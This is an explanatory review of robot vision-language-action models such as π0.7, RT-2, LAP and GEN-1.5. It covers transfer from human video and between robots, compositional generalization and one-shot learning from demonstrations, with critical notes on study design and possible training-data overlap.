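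Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to do without such methods in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They fine-tuned π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, on human video with the same training objectives as for robot data. The people in the videos wore one camera on the head and one on each wrist, because the robot has wrist cameras too. Software tracked 17 points on each hand. The researchers used the palm, middle finger and ring finger to compute a position and orientation, which they treated as those of the tip of a robot arm. They expressed each movement relative to the current position, so that "ten centimetres forward" means the same for a hand as for a gripper. They left out the opening and closing of the gripper because it is hard to tell from video how far a hand is open, so the model had to learn to control the gripper from robot data.

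The researchers recorded five hours of human video for egg sorting and three hours for each of three other tasks. This video made up half of the fine-tuning data, and the other half was robot recordings of the most similar task. In each case the human video covered something the robot recordings did not. They trained the comparison model on robot recordings only.

| Task | What only the human video covered | Robot data only | With human video |
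|---|---|---|---|
| Putting bottles on a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Putting eggs into cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give success rates, the third gives the share of objects the robot put in the right place, and the fourth gives sorting accuracy. The robot sorted eggs little better than chance without human video, and adding the video led it to place an average of four more eggs out of twelve correctly. Kareer and colleagues describe the overall gain as nearly double. That fits the spice rack and the dresser, but the score for clearing a table rose by only about a fifth.

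The version that Kareer and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in July 2026 added a harder task, in which the robot sorts tools into two compartments of a toolbox and latches the lids. The robot data contained the separate movements, but only the human video showed them combined. Adding the video raised task progress by 59 percentage points.

The conference version also sorts failures into two types. In a reasoning failure, the robot attempts the wrong step or puts an object in the wrong place. In a dexterity failure, it attempts the right step but fumbles. Human video cut reasoning failures from 39% to 6% on the spice rack, from 62% to 23% on the dresser and from 39% to 13% on the table. Dexterity failures changed little on the spice rack and the table but rose from 12% to 26% on the dresser, perhaps because the robot now got far enough to fumble. So on these tasks, the robot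 mostly learned from the video what to do and where things go.

Egg sorting was the exception. Dexterity failures fell from 43% to 15%, but reasoning failures stayed at about 50%. This is odd because egg sorting was the only task meant to teach a new idea. It may be because a robot that sorts 78% of twelve eggs correctly still misplaces two or three, so an attempt can count as a reasoning failure even though the robot has partly learned to sort.

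Human video also affected how the robot turned instructions into movement. In the spice rack and dresser tasks, one part of the system writes the next step in words and another part carries it out. Training only one of these parts on human video helped less than training both. When only the first part was trained on the video, the second carried out its commands incorrectly. For example, when told to pick up a spice bottle, the robot would pick up one already on the tray.

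Kareer and colleagues then compared human video with similar amounts of data from the target robot. The two were about equally useful for the eggs and the dresser, but robot data was clearly better for clearing a table. (The paper reports 65% with robot data and 25% with human video, which is hard to reconcile with the 63% it reports for human video elsewhere.) For the same task, they also recorded 400 demonstrations on a different robot arm, a UR5. Like the human video, these helped, but less than data from the target robot. This supports treating a person as another kind of robot, though the comparison with the UR5 covers only one task.

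### Whether the ability emerges with more robot data

To find out what made the transfer possible, Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment from six starting points. The first was a vision-language model with no robot pretraining. The next four were pretrained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the scene-task combinations in the company's data for the target robots. The last was pretrained on all of that data plus data from many other robots. From each starting point, the researchers trained one model with human video and one without, and measured transfer as the difference in score.

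Human video did not help at 0% or 25% of the pretraining data but clearly did at 75% and 100%, and data from other robots increased the benefit further. On the dresser task, the video brought no gain up to 50% and may even have done harm. On egg sorting, according to Physical Intelligence, the model without human video stopped improving after about 60% of the pretraining data, while the model with it kept improving. Kareer and colleagues conclude that transfer emerges once the diversity of pretraining passes "a critical threshold".

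The researchers varied the data and kept the architecture the same. Wei and colleagues compare models of different sizes, so this is not emergence in their sense. The researchers present diversity as the variable, but the more diverse datasets were also larger, and Physical Intelligence itself credits "the increase in the quantity and diversity" of robot data. A test of diversity alone would keep the number of hours fixed and vary the number of scenes and tasks those hours cover.

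The evidence for a threshold is also thin, with six points on each of four tasks and 20 to 40 trials per experiment. A gain too small to detect at 25% but clear at 75% could have grown steadily from the start. All-or-nothing scoring sharpens the curve on two of the tasks. On the spice rack task, the robot gets credit only if it places all three bottles. If the bottles succeed or fail independently, the rise from 32% to 71% corresponds to a rise from 68% to 89% per bottle. The scores for eggs and table clearing give partial credit, however, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the whole pattern.

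Another possibility is that the threshold lies in basic handling. Human video mostly reduced reasoning failures, so a model with little robot pretraining may have learned what to do from the video but lacked the handling skill to do it. The best evidence against this explanation comes from tasks where results with and without human video diverged as pretraining increased. On egg sorting, increasing pretraining beyond 50% did not improve the model without human video, but it kept increasing the benefit of the video. If pretraining had only improved handling, the model without video should also have placed more eggs correctly.

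Two studies from 2026 varied the amount of human video instead of robot data, and both found gradual improvement. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video and then fine-tuned each on robot demonstrations of difficult hand tasks, such as drawing liquid into a syringe. Average task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The error in predicting human hand movements closely followed

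$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln D$$

where $D$ is the amount of video. The paper gives $D$ in hours, but the formula would then produce a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours, so the unit must be thousands of hours. Each doubling of the data lowers the error by the same 0.002, with no sign of a threshold between 1,000 and 20,000 hours.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, ran a more tightly controlled test. They kept the robot data fixed and varied the human video, using 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of about 1,850 hours. They trained both a VLA and a world action model, which predicts future images along with movements. Increasing the video from 1% to 100% reduced the error in predicting where a real robot's wrists would move by 20.2% for the VLA and 18.8% for the world action model. After fine-tuning in a simulated kitchen, the VLA trained on all the video succeeded in 105 of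 240 trials, compared with 92 for the one trained on 1%, a modest gain for a hundredfold increase in human video.

Errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position did not decline consistently, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to hand-tracking errors and differences between human and robot hands. Kareer and colleagues also found that dexterity transfers less well than knowing what to do. Zheng and colleagues saw large gains on tasks that depend on the fingers, but they had more than ten times as much video and converted human hand poses into joint angles for a robot hand. Their results were less reliable when they used fingertip positions, as Yuan and colleagues did.

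The variety of human video seems to matter as well as the quantity. Yuan and colleagues found that wrist error was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high with video from a single collection as with a mixture of about the same size, although the two conditions also differed in robot supervision.

Some models may not need hand tracking. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that 10 to 20 minutes of plain video, from people or from another robot, improved average progress on nine tasks that were new to the target robot. The model learned from this video only by predicting the images. Success rates remained moderate, and the model had already been pretrained on data from the target robot.

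### Shared representations as an explanation

Kareer and colleagues attribute their result to the model's internal representations. They argue from a t-SNE plot that, with enough varied pretraining, the model represents a human hand and a robot gripper similarly when they do the same thing, so what it learns from one applies to the other.

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. t-SNE, a method that Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, draws such lists as points on a flat page. For each pair of inputs $i$ and $j$ it computes a similarity $p_{ij}$ between the original lists and a similarity $q_{ij}$ between the points on the page. It then moves the points around to make this sum as small as possible:

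$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

A pair that is close in the network but far apart on the page adds much more to the sum than a pair that is far apart in the network but close on the page. Close neighbours therefore usually stay together, but points that overlap on the page may be far apart in the network. The sizes of the groups and the gaps between them mean little, and the picture can change with the method's settings and random starting positions.

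Physical Intelligence published plots for three of the six starting points: no robot pretraining, 50%, and the full mixture with other robots. Human and robot examples form separate groups in the first two plots and overlap in the third. All three models were fine-tuned on the same data, so the difference must come from pretraining. Human video already helped at 75%, but there is no plot for that starting point, so the plots do not show whether the overlap and the benefit appear together. Even if they do, the overlap could be a side effect of better pretraining rather than the cause of the transfer. To test for a cause, researchers would have to change the representations and see whether the robot's behaviour changes, as Baherwani and colleagues did when they inserted attention patterns into an earlier copy of a language model.

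Yuan and colleagues measured the separation directly, without a plot. They divided the distance between the average human representation $\mu_h$ and the average robot representation $\mu_r$ by the typical spread $s$ within each group:

$$R = \frac{\lVert \mu_h - \mu_r \rVert}{s}$$

$R$ fell in the VLA as they added human video, which the explanation predicts. In the world action model, $R$ showed no consistent decline in any of the layers they examined, yet wrist error fell almost as much as in the VLA. Human and robot representations therefore don't have to converge overall for transfer to occur. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts future images has to represent whether an image shows a hand or a gripper. It could still represent the movement similarly for both, which comparing averages would miss. The explanation remains plausible for VLAs, but nobody has shown that it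 is the cause.

### Folding shirts on a different robot

Transfer from one robot to another avoids some of these problems, because both robots have grippers and precise records of their movements. Ai and colleagues tested it with π0.7, the model from the air fryer experiment, on tasks where the robots differed more and more from each other. Older models also did well at setting a table on another robot when the data came from several types of robot. When the data for packing a bag came only from a large robot and the test was on a small one, π0.5 did poorly, but π0.6 and π0.7 still did well. The hardest task was putting shirts into a bag, with transfer from a small two-armed robot to a large single arm, and π0.7 did much better on it than the older models.

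The most striking test of π0.7 was folding a T-shirt with a pair of UR5e arms. Most of the folding data came from light two-armed robots, and none came from the UR5e pair. The UR5e is a longer and much heavier industrial arm, and people find it harder to control precisely. In this set-up the arms also stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. π0.7 achieved 85.6% task progress and an 80% success rate when given generated pictures of what the scene should look like next, and did less well without them.

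For comparison, the company recruited ten of its most experienced teleoperators, with an average of 375 hours at the controls. They knew the light robots well but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without practice, starting from the same shirt position and with the same time limit as the model. They achieved 90.9% task progress and an 80.6% success rate. (Thirty attempts can give 80.0% or 83.3% but not 80.6%, so the researchers must have counted or averaged in some other way.)

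The comparison is fair in that neither the people nor the model had done this task on this robot. It also puts the 80% in context by showing how hard the task is for people who can already fold shirts by remote control. But it measures people only on their first three tries with an awkward machine. An operator would probably improve within an hour, and the study doesn't show how the model would compare after that. With so few attempts, the true success rates could also differ considerably in either direction, even though the measured rates were nearly identical.

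The model used different movements from those demonstrated on the light robots. Operators of the light robots often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the arm's position better. In the bagging task, operators of the small robot held the bag open with one arm and put the shirt in with the other. On the larger robot, π0.7 picked up the shirt and dropped it in with a single arm.

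Ai and colleagues say that the model discovered these strategies. For bagging, the hardware largely determines the strategy, because a robot with one arm can't hold the bag open with a second. The vertical grasp is better evidence of adaptation, but the model may not have invented it. π0.7 had trained on the UR5e arms doing other tasks, including packing a bag into a backpack and stacking food containers, and it may have learned there how these arms usually pick things up. If so, it applied those habits to a task it already knew. This is still useful, because a company could record a delicate task on a cheap, light robot and then run it on an industrial one, though with a lower success rate. Ai and colleagues report 60% to 80% for new tasks and new pairings of task and robot, and often more than 90% for tasks in the training data.

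### Robots that are absent from the training data

Results are much worse when the robot is new. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock et al., 2026) tested several publicly released VLAs on three single-arm robots that were not in the models' training data. One was a Franka arm, a common research model, with an unfamiliar gripper and wrist camera. The tasks were simple, such as putting an object into a container or pulling a tissue from a box. All the released models had a success rate of zero. According to the paper, even changing the gripper or camera position is often enough to make such models fail.

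Most of these models also failed on a robot that was in the training data, so their zero scores on new robots are weak evidence about transfer. A version of π0.5 that its developers had fine-tuned for one standard Franka set-up is more informative. It worked well on that set-up but failed on all three new robots, including the other Franka.

Zha and colleagues argue that the cause is the way models learn movements. VLAs usually train on numerical commands or abstract tokens, which have little to do with what a vision-language model has already learned. Zha and colleagues converted each recorded movement into a phrase such as "move forward 5 cm" and trained the vision-language model to predict the phrase, while a separate module learned the exact motion. The resulting model, LAP-3B, succeeded in just over half of its attempts on the three new robots, with 20 attempts per task. A model with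 the same architecture and data, but with π0.5's movement tokens in place of phrases, succeeded about half as often. The way a model represents movement can therefore matter a great deal, even when the amount and diversity of data stay the same. Kareer and colleagues held this representation constant in their experiments.

Like Kareer and colleagues, Zha and colleagues present a t-SNE plot in which training robots and new robots overlap. To support it, they measured errors in predicting movements on recordings from new robots, which were 0.151 for LAP-3B and 0.168 for the version trained on π0.5's tokens. They also trained versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Prediction error fell steadily with size for models trained on phrases, while models trained on π0.5's tokens stopped improving and then got worse. They measured this on held-out data from the training mixture, so it does not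 show how size affects transfer to new robots.

*LAP* makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. The preprint described transfer to unseen "robot embodiments", and the conference version changed this to unseen single-arm manipulators. Transfer to a robot with two arms or a hand with fingers would be a larger step.

Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model on human video, with the motion converted into movements for a robot hand with 22 controllable joints. They then moved the model to a Unitree G1, a humanoid with shorter arms and three-fingered hands with 7 joints. After training that included a small amount of G1 data, the model beat one without the human pretraining by more than 30 percentage points in success rate on both test tasks. Both models had trained on the same G1 recordings, so the recordings alone can't explain the gain. For a developer with a new robot, recording a few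 hours of data on it and relying on transfer for the rest currently looks more dependable than using a model that has never controlled it.

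## Combining learned skills to do a new task

π0.7 folded a shirt with an unfamiliar pair of arms after training on data that showed other robots folding shirts. But Physical Intelligence had recorded no robot doing the whole air fryer task. The company attributes the air fryer result to compositional generalization, which means doing a new task by combining skills learned separately. Ai and colleagues compare it to a language model that can translate English into French and write JSON, a format for structured data. Such a model can produce a French translation in JSON without having trained on that pairing.

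Roboticists want robots to combine learned skills because nobody can record every task. Four objects, four containers and four buttons allow 64 different three-step tasks, and an ordinary kitchen has far more of each.

### Familiar parts in a new combination

Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, define compositional generalization in a way that researchers can check against a dataset. They define a skill as an operation paired with the thing it applies to, such as picking up the yellow cube or placing an object on the green plate. A robot generalizes compositionally if it can do a task that requires only skills found in its demonstrations, but in a combination they never show. For example, if the demonstrations only show the yellow cube being put on the yellow plate and the green cube on the green plate, a robot that can put the yellow cube on the green plate has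 generalized compositionally.

Recognizing a new object by name is a different ability. If someone tells the same robot to put the cube on a saucer, the movement hardly changes. The robot only has to recognize a saucer, which a model can learn to do from captioned pictures on the web.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, express the difference mathematically. They treat an instruction as a list $l$ of items, for instance an object, a container and a button. The training data follow a distribution $p$ and the test follows a distribution $q$. The difference $\Delta$ between the model's average loss on the test and in training then has an upper limit:

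$$|\Delta| \le M\Big(\lVert q(l_i)-p(l_i)\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert q(l_{-i}\mid l_i)-p(l_{-i}\mid l_i)\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert q(z,a\mid l)-p(z,a\mid l)\rVert_1\Big)$$

$M$ is an upper bound on the loss, $l_i$ is one item in the instruction, $l_{-i}$ is the rest of the instruction, $z$ is what the robot senses and $a$ is its movement. Each pair of double bars measures how much two distributions differ. The first term is large when the test involves items that were rare or absent in training. The second is large when familiar items appear in unfamiliar combinations, and the last is large when the scenes or the movements they call for are new. A clean test of compositional generalization uses only familiar items, so a failure can't be due to an unknown object.

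*Arm-wise Compositional Generalization in Dual-Arm Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses an even stricter standard. It describes each task for a two-armed robot as a graph that records which arm does what to which object, and in what order. A task counts as a test of combining skills only if the training data includes its types of skill but not its whole graph. For example, a robot that learned to pick up bowls with its left arm first may have to start with its right. Physical Intelligence uses a looser standard for π0.7, calling a task "unseen" if the company did not deliberately collect data for it.

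### RT-2 and knowledge from the web

Google's RT-2, one of the earliest VLAs, shows how much a robot can do by recognizing things. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained vision-language models with up to 55 billion parameters on a mixture of web data and robot demonstrations. Lee (2026) reports in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that Google had spent 17 months collecting more than 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots. The robots mostly picked things up, moved them, and opened and closed drawers.

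In one trial, researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with photos of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift, and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although the robot demonstrations used to train the model contained nothing about her. The model had learned from the web what she looks like and from the demonstrations how to move a can towards something.

Brohan and colleagues called such abilities emergent, meaning that the abilities came from web training and went beyond the robot demonstrations. They tested whether the robot could understand symbols ("move apple to 3"), reason about the scene ("move the apple to cup with same color") and recognize people. The best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1, a 35-million-parameter model that Google had trained on the same robot data but without a large vision-language model.

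That comparison changes both the model's size and its web knowledge, but other experiments in the paper help separate the two effects. A 5-billion-parameter version trained from random weights, with no web pretraining, did very poorly. Versions that kept training on web data alongside the robot data generalized better than those that trained on robot data alone, probably because they forgot less of what they had learned from the web. The 55-billion-parameter model also generalized better than the 5-billion one.

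RT-2 learned no new movements from web data. Brohan and colleagues had expected this, and they list it among the model's limitations. They suspected that the robot data contained too few different skills, and suggested human video as a possible remedy. Even the model's best-known piece of reasoning, choosing a rock as an improvised hammer, only required the robot to pick up the rock with an ordinary grasp, not to hammer with it.

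### How people steer π0.7

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, fewer than a tenth as many as the largest RT-2. Ai and colleagues put most of their effort into what the model receives along with the camera images. In an example prompt from their paper, the task is "peel vegetables" and the current step is "pick up the peeler". The prompt also asks for a speed of 8,000, a quality of 5 and no mistakes, and specifies control by joint angles. The speed is the length of the whole task in time steps, so 8,000 means 160 seconds on a robot that carries out 50 commands a second.

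The text for the current step can come from a person or from a second network, the high-level policy, which has the same basic design as π0.7. A third network, with 14 billion parameters, uses that text and the current camera images to generate subgoal images, which show how the scene should look once the step is done. These images can show details that the text leaves out, such as how the gripper should hold the handle when the instruction is "Open the fridge door". The image network makes a new set whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed. Each set takes about 1.25 seconds to generate on four data-centre processors, while the robot keeps moving.

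Ai and colleagues built the third network from an existing image generator trained on web-scale data, then trained it further on robot recordings, human video and other images. The network therefore gives π0.7 another source of web knowledge, in the form of a picture of the desired result.

The model trains on prompts with parts randomly left out, so it learns to work with whichever parts the operators provide. Only a quarter of the examples contain subgoal images, and 15% have no labels for speed, quality or mistakes.

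The labels are what allow π0.7 to learn from poor recordings without copying them. In simplified form, a model without labels learns the mixture

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_{q} P(q \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid o, q)$$

where $o$ is what the robot senses, $a$ is the movement and $q$ is the quality of the recording. If 40% of the recordings of some situation show a fumble, a perfect imitator will fumble there about 40% of the time. A model that receives the label learns $\pi(a \mid o, q)$ for each quality, and the operators can ask for $q = 5$. The poor recordings are still useful because they contain objects and awkward situations that the good ones lack. For speed, the operators choose a length that only 15% of the recordings of the task beat.

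Ai and colleagues can strengthen the effect further when the model is running. At each step in generating a movement, the model computes one direction with the labels and another without them, then amplifies the difference.

Besides the laundry experiment with eight versions of the model, the researchers tested the labels on espresso making, box building and two laundry tasks. Performance fell on all four when they removed the labels, and also when they kept the labels but removed the recordings of robots' own attempts. Successes per hour fell most. All four tasks were in the training data, so these results measure skill at known tasks. They relate to new tasks indirectly, because the labels let the company train on a wider range of recordings.

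### Instructions that contradict the training data

A robot can appear to understand instructions when it is only doing what usually happens in a scene. If every recording with a yellow cube in front of the gripper ends at the yellow plate, the model can predict the movements from the picture and ignore the words. Yang and colleagues call this a vision shortcut. They found that VLAs fine-tuned on a set of demonstrations often did well on the combinations in that set but struggled with new combinations of the same skills.

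Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 for this weakness by having it reverse two tasks from its training data. The recordings of clearing a table show robots putting trash in the trash can and dishes in a bin for washing up. In the reversed task, the robot had to put seven dishes and utensils in the trash and five pieces of trash in the dish bin. The recordings also show robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave, and the company had collected no recordings of the opposite. In the test, the robot had to move a plate from the microwave to the fridge.

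The older models π0.5 and π0.6 struggled with both tasks, and π0.7 did much better. On the microwave task, π0.7 needed the subgoal images to succeed. The image generator could draw a plate inside a fridge on request, which gave π0.7 a picture to work towards that contradicted the habit. The image generator was therefore partly responsible for π0.7 following that instruction.

A robot that follows its old habit gets no points on the table task, because every object ends up in the wrong place. On the microwave task, however, four of the six points are for opening and closing the two doors, which the robot must do whichever way the food is going. It could reach 67% task progress without moving the food, so a middling score is weak evidence that it understood the instruction.

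Two other experiments suggest that models often have the skills for a new combination but fail to apply the right one. Yang and colleagues developed CRAFT, a training method that takes a recorded image and replaces its instruction with one for a combination that nobody demonstrated. No recording shows the right movement for this new pair of image and instruction, but another recording shows the skill that the instruction calls for at that moment. CRAFT takes the model's internal representation of the required skill from the new pair, combines it with the representation of the scene in the other recording, and trains the model to predict the movement made there. The skill representation then has to depend on the instruction, because the image in the new pair would point to the wrong action.

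CRAFT raised success on new combinations for three VLAs in two sets of simulated tasks, and for π0.5 on a real robot, without any extra demonstrations. Wang and colleagues found something similar in their own simulation. A model trained on only a few combinations succeeded on 0.4% of attempts at new ones, and on 54.7% after fine-tuning on a single demonstration per task. One demonstration is very little to learn grasping from, but it may be enough to connect an instruction to a grasp the model has already learned.

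These findings matter to anyone who adapts a general robot model to their own workplace. A model fine-tuned on a small set of tidy demonstrations can learn to ignore instructions, and success on the demonstrated tasks would not reveal the problem.

### New tasks in the kitchen

The simplest of π0.7's new tasks take only a few movements. The robot pressed down the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, wiped objects such as a ruler and headphones, and spun others such as a desk fan and a set of gears. Physical Intelligence had not collected robot data for any of these tasks. The model could do them from a plain instruction, and subgoal images made little difference. Ashwin Balakrishna, a researcher at the company, recounts in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* that he had bought the gear set on a whim and was surprised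 when the robot turned a gear on request.

Longer tasks were much harder. When the robot was told only to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed part of the task. The company shows this attempt on video but gives no score for it. Ai and colleagues say in the paper that simply asking the robot to do a long, unfamiliar task would not work, because such tasks have several stages and can take up to five minutes.

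The researchers therefore had a person coach the robot with one short instruction at a time. For the air fryer, the person told it to grasp the handle with the left hand, open the fryer, pick up the sweet potato with the right hand, put it in and close the fryer. The robot did far better with coaching, and better still when it also had subgoal images. With coaching, it could also empty an air fryer and toast a bagel. The older models did very badly with the same kind of help, mostly because they couldn't follow the instructions reliably.

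With coaching, a person decides which skills the task needs and in what order, so the experiment tests whether the robot can carry out each one on an appliance it hardly knows. That is still difficult, since the robot has to find the handle and pull the basket out in the right direction. But working out the sequence, which the person did here, is a large part of combining skills. *Arm-wise Compositional Generalization in Dual-Arm Vision-Language-Action Models* explicitly divides the work in the same way. Its robots receive instructions for each arm at each phase, and the experiments measure only whether they can execute the new combination.

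The company then used the coaching instructions to train the high-level policy, which learned to give π0.7 the same kind of commands. On five tasks, including the air fryer and the bagel, the robot did roughly as well without a person coaching it as it had with one. Nobody had to record new movements, which would save a good deal of work. But the training data now included the sequence of steps, so these runs don't test whether the system can plan a new task on its own. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, told reporters that people can't yet ask the robot to go and make some toast.

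Results also depend heavily on wording. Lucy Shi, another of the company's researchers, said an early version of the air fryer experiment had a success rate of 5%, and half an hour spent improving the instructions raised it to 95%. BusinessGhana doesn't give the number of attempts. If the figures are roughly right, a failed attempt is poor evidence that a robot lacks a skill. The successes are also harder to interpret, because the researchers improved the wording on the same task they were testing. Someone with a different appliance would need to do that work again, and a fair comparison with older models would include half an hour spent improving the instructions for each one.

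The robot's success rate is 60% to 80% on unseen tasks and often above 90% on familiar ones. It therefore fails at least twice as often on new tasks as on most of the familiar ones, and at least four times as often in the worst cases.

### Which data make new combinations possible

If π0.7 combines skills, it should do better on new tasks after training on a wider variety of old ones. Ai and colleagues tested this by training two more versions of the model, one without the 20% of the robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and one without a random 20%, so that both had the same amount of data. On some of the short unseen tasks, the full model and the version without the random 20% both did much better than the version without the most varied 20%.

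This is a better-controlled test of diversity than the one in the human-video experiments, where the more varied datasets were also larger. The result fits the idea that variety helps a model combine skills. But the most varied part of the data is also a likely place to find an occasional recording of someone turning a gear or wiping a ruler, so removing it may have hurt the model by removing close matches to the test tasks. To separate the two explanations, researchers could remove only the recordings most similar to each test task and keep the rest of the varied data.

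Wang and colleagues generated simulated demonstrations for 64 tasks, each combining one of four objects, one of four containers and one of four buttons. They trained models on some of the combinations and tested them on the others, with every object, container and button appearing in training at least once. With 4 training tasks, the models succeeded on less than 1% of attempts at new combinations. The rate rose to 24% with 8 tasks and 82% with 16. The total number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the gain came from spreading them over more tasks.

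The pairs in the training data explain much of this. A new task contains three pairs: object and container, object and button, container and button. Models did better on new tasks when more of those pairs had appeared in training. One can cover all the pairs with surprisingly few tasks. If the objects, containers and buttons each have numbers from 0 to 3, one way is to take every object $o$ with every container $c$ and choose the button

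$$b = (o + c) \bmod 4$$

This gives 16 tasks in which each of the 48 possible pairs appears exactly once. Wang and colleagues trained a model on such a set and got 78.2% success on the other 48 tasks, compared with 78.6% when they trained on all 64. When demonstrations were scarce, the smaller set worked better because the model saw more examples of each task.

These models worked only in simulation. Their image-processing component had learned from web pictures, but the models received their instructions as numbers and had no knowledge of language. Wang and colleagues also warn that longer tasks may require data that cover larger groups of items. Tasks whose steps depend on each other also need examples of that dependence. For instance, putting food into an air fryer only makes sense once the basket is open. Even so, the results suggest that a robot can learn to handle many new combinations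 without practising each one, if the data cover the right relations between their parts.

Levine told reporters that once a model starts to recombine what it knows, its abilities are "going up more than linearly with the amount of data". The π0.7 paper does not measure this relationship. It compares three versions of the training data on new tasks, which is enough to show that variety helps but not that abilities grow faster than linearly with more data.

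### What counts as unseen

Physical Intelligence wanted to know where the robot had learned about air fryers. Ai and colleagues report that the two recordings of a robot closing one come from a home, and that their labels describe pushing the basket in and moving it to the left side of the counter. The researchers also found material showing a Franka research arm with an air fryer in DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. BusinessGhana reports two recordings in total, one of them from the public dataset, but the company lists the DROID material in addition to the two from the home.

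The DROID material is the main point of dispute. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in Physical Intelligence's own video of it, the Franka arm opens the air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. That is structurally very close to loading a sweet potato. The Decoder compares the case to contamination in language models, where the training text contains a test question or a close variant of it. In its original announcement, Physical Intelligence described the recordings as looking quite different from what its mobile robot did in the experiment.

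Both descriptions are accurate. Under the definition from Yang and colleagues, compositional generalization requires the separate skills to be in the training data, so finding a robot that closes an air fryer there does not count against the claim that the model combined skills. The DROID recording is more of a problem because it shows several of the skills already combined in the right order. The new task differs from that recording in having a sweet potato instead of a bottle, a different robot and a final step of closing the basket. RT-2 could already handle that kind of object swap, and the change of robot is a matter of transfer between embodiments. The air fryer task is therefore weaker evidence for combining skills than it would be if the training data had contained the parts only separately.

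Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate seen tasks from unseen ones, and that the model may succeed mainly by "remixing" what it has seen in other situations. They argue, however, that remixing "is the essence of compositional generalization". They add that the practical result is much the same either way, because the user can ask for a task without anyone first collecting data for it.

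If the robot can already cook a sweet potato, the person who wants one has no reason to care whether it combined four recordings or adapted one. The difference matters more for predicting what the robot will do next. If it needs a close match in the training data, it will fail at tasks that have none, and neither the user nor the company can easily tell which tasks those are. Shi says it is very hard to know "where it will succeed or fail".

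The most direct check would be to retrain the model without any air fryer recordings, but full training runs are expensive, and if the search for those recordings missed some, the same doubt would remain. The reversed tasks partly avoid this problem. The table-clearing test requires putting dishes in the trash, while the closest recordings show robots putting them in the dish bin, so a robot that merely repeated those recordings would score zero. Although this task is much less impressive to watch than cooking, π0.7's success at it is harder to explain by a lucky match in the data.

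## Learning from one demonstration and improvising

π0.7 did much better with the air fryer when a person told it what to do at each step, but some physical skills are hard to put into words. Few people could describe exactly how to press two Lego bricks together, though almost anyone could show it. In August 2026 Generalist AI, the company that trained GEN-0, announced a robot model that people can instruct by showing. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a robot that attempts a task right after receiving a single recording of it, with no change to the model's weights.

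### How GEN-1.5 uses a recording

GEN-1.5 has a 30-second input window that holds video, readings of the robot's own position and any instructions in words. To show the robot a task, an operator places a recording of 3 to 12 seconds in this window. The recording, which Generalist calls a physical prompt, contains images and movements from either a person using a pair of handheld grippers or a robot's earlier run. The remaining 18 to 27 seconds hold the robot's latest camera and sensor data, so the model predicts each movement from both the example and the robot's progress so far.

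Generalist tested the model on ten short tasks, such as opening zippers, twisting lids off jars and taking money out of a wallet. With one recording in the context window, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. Fine-tuning the model on five minutes of recordings per task, or about 50 demonstrations, raised the average to 83%. This took only ten gradient steps, which are small adjustments of the weights, each calculated from a batch of examples. On one task, a single step on one minute of data gave a success rate of 66.5%. Generalist says earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of steps to learn a new task.

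Generalist does not report how often the robot does the same ten tasks with no recording in the window. That number is important because a robot facing a closed jar may well try to open it without any prompt, since people in the training data do the same.

An experiment with a different model suggests how much this could matter. Li, Han and colleagues (*In-context Robot Learning Made Simple*, 2026) trained a simulated robot to follow video demonstrations, and a version that did not receive the videos. On combinations of familiar tasks, the robot succeeded 72% of the time with the video and 62% without it. On seven tasks absent from the training data, the rates were 66% and 26%. If GEN-1.5's ten tasks were familiar, the recording may have contributed little to the 59%.

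One of Generalist's more unusual prompts was a recording made entirely in a simulator. A real robot then did the task, even with objects of a different size in different places. The company says the pretraining data contained no simulated video or physics. Roboticists normally transfer skills from simulation by training a model on the task in a simulator, but here the model only had a few seconds of simulated experience in its input. A scripted program could produce such recordings, so for some tasks nobody would have to record a physical demonstration.

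In another case, a person did the task with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras, and the robot did it immediately afterwards. Generalist says only that this works "in some cases" and gives no success rate. Kareer and colleagues needed hours of human video and fine-tuning for a similar transfer from human to robot.

The researchers also put two separate recordings in the window, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot did both tasks in a single run and, between them, made movements that were in neither recording, such as shifting its grip. As with the coaching of π0.7, a person chose the skills and their order. The order was also easy to infer, since the robot can't reach the money until the pouch is open. Two tasks that could be done in either order would better test whether the model follows the sequence of the prompts.

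### Earlier imitation systems and GPT-3

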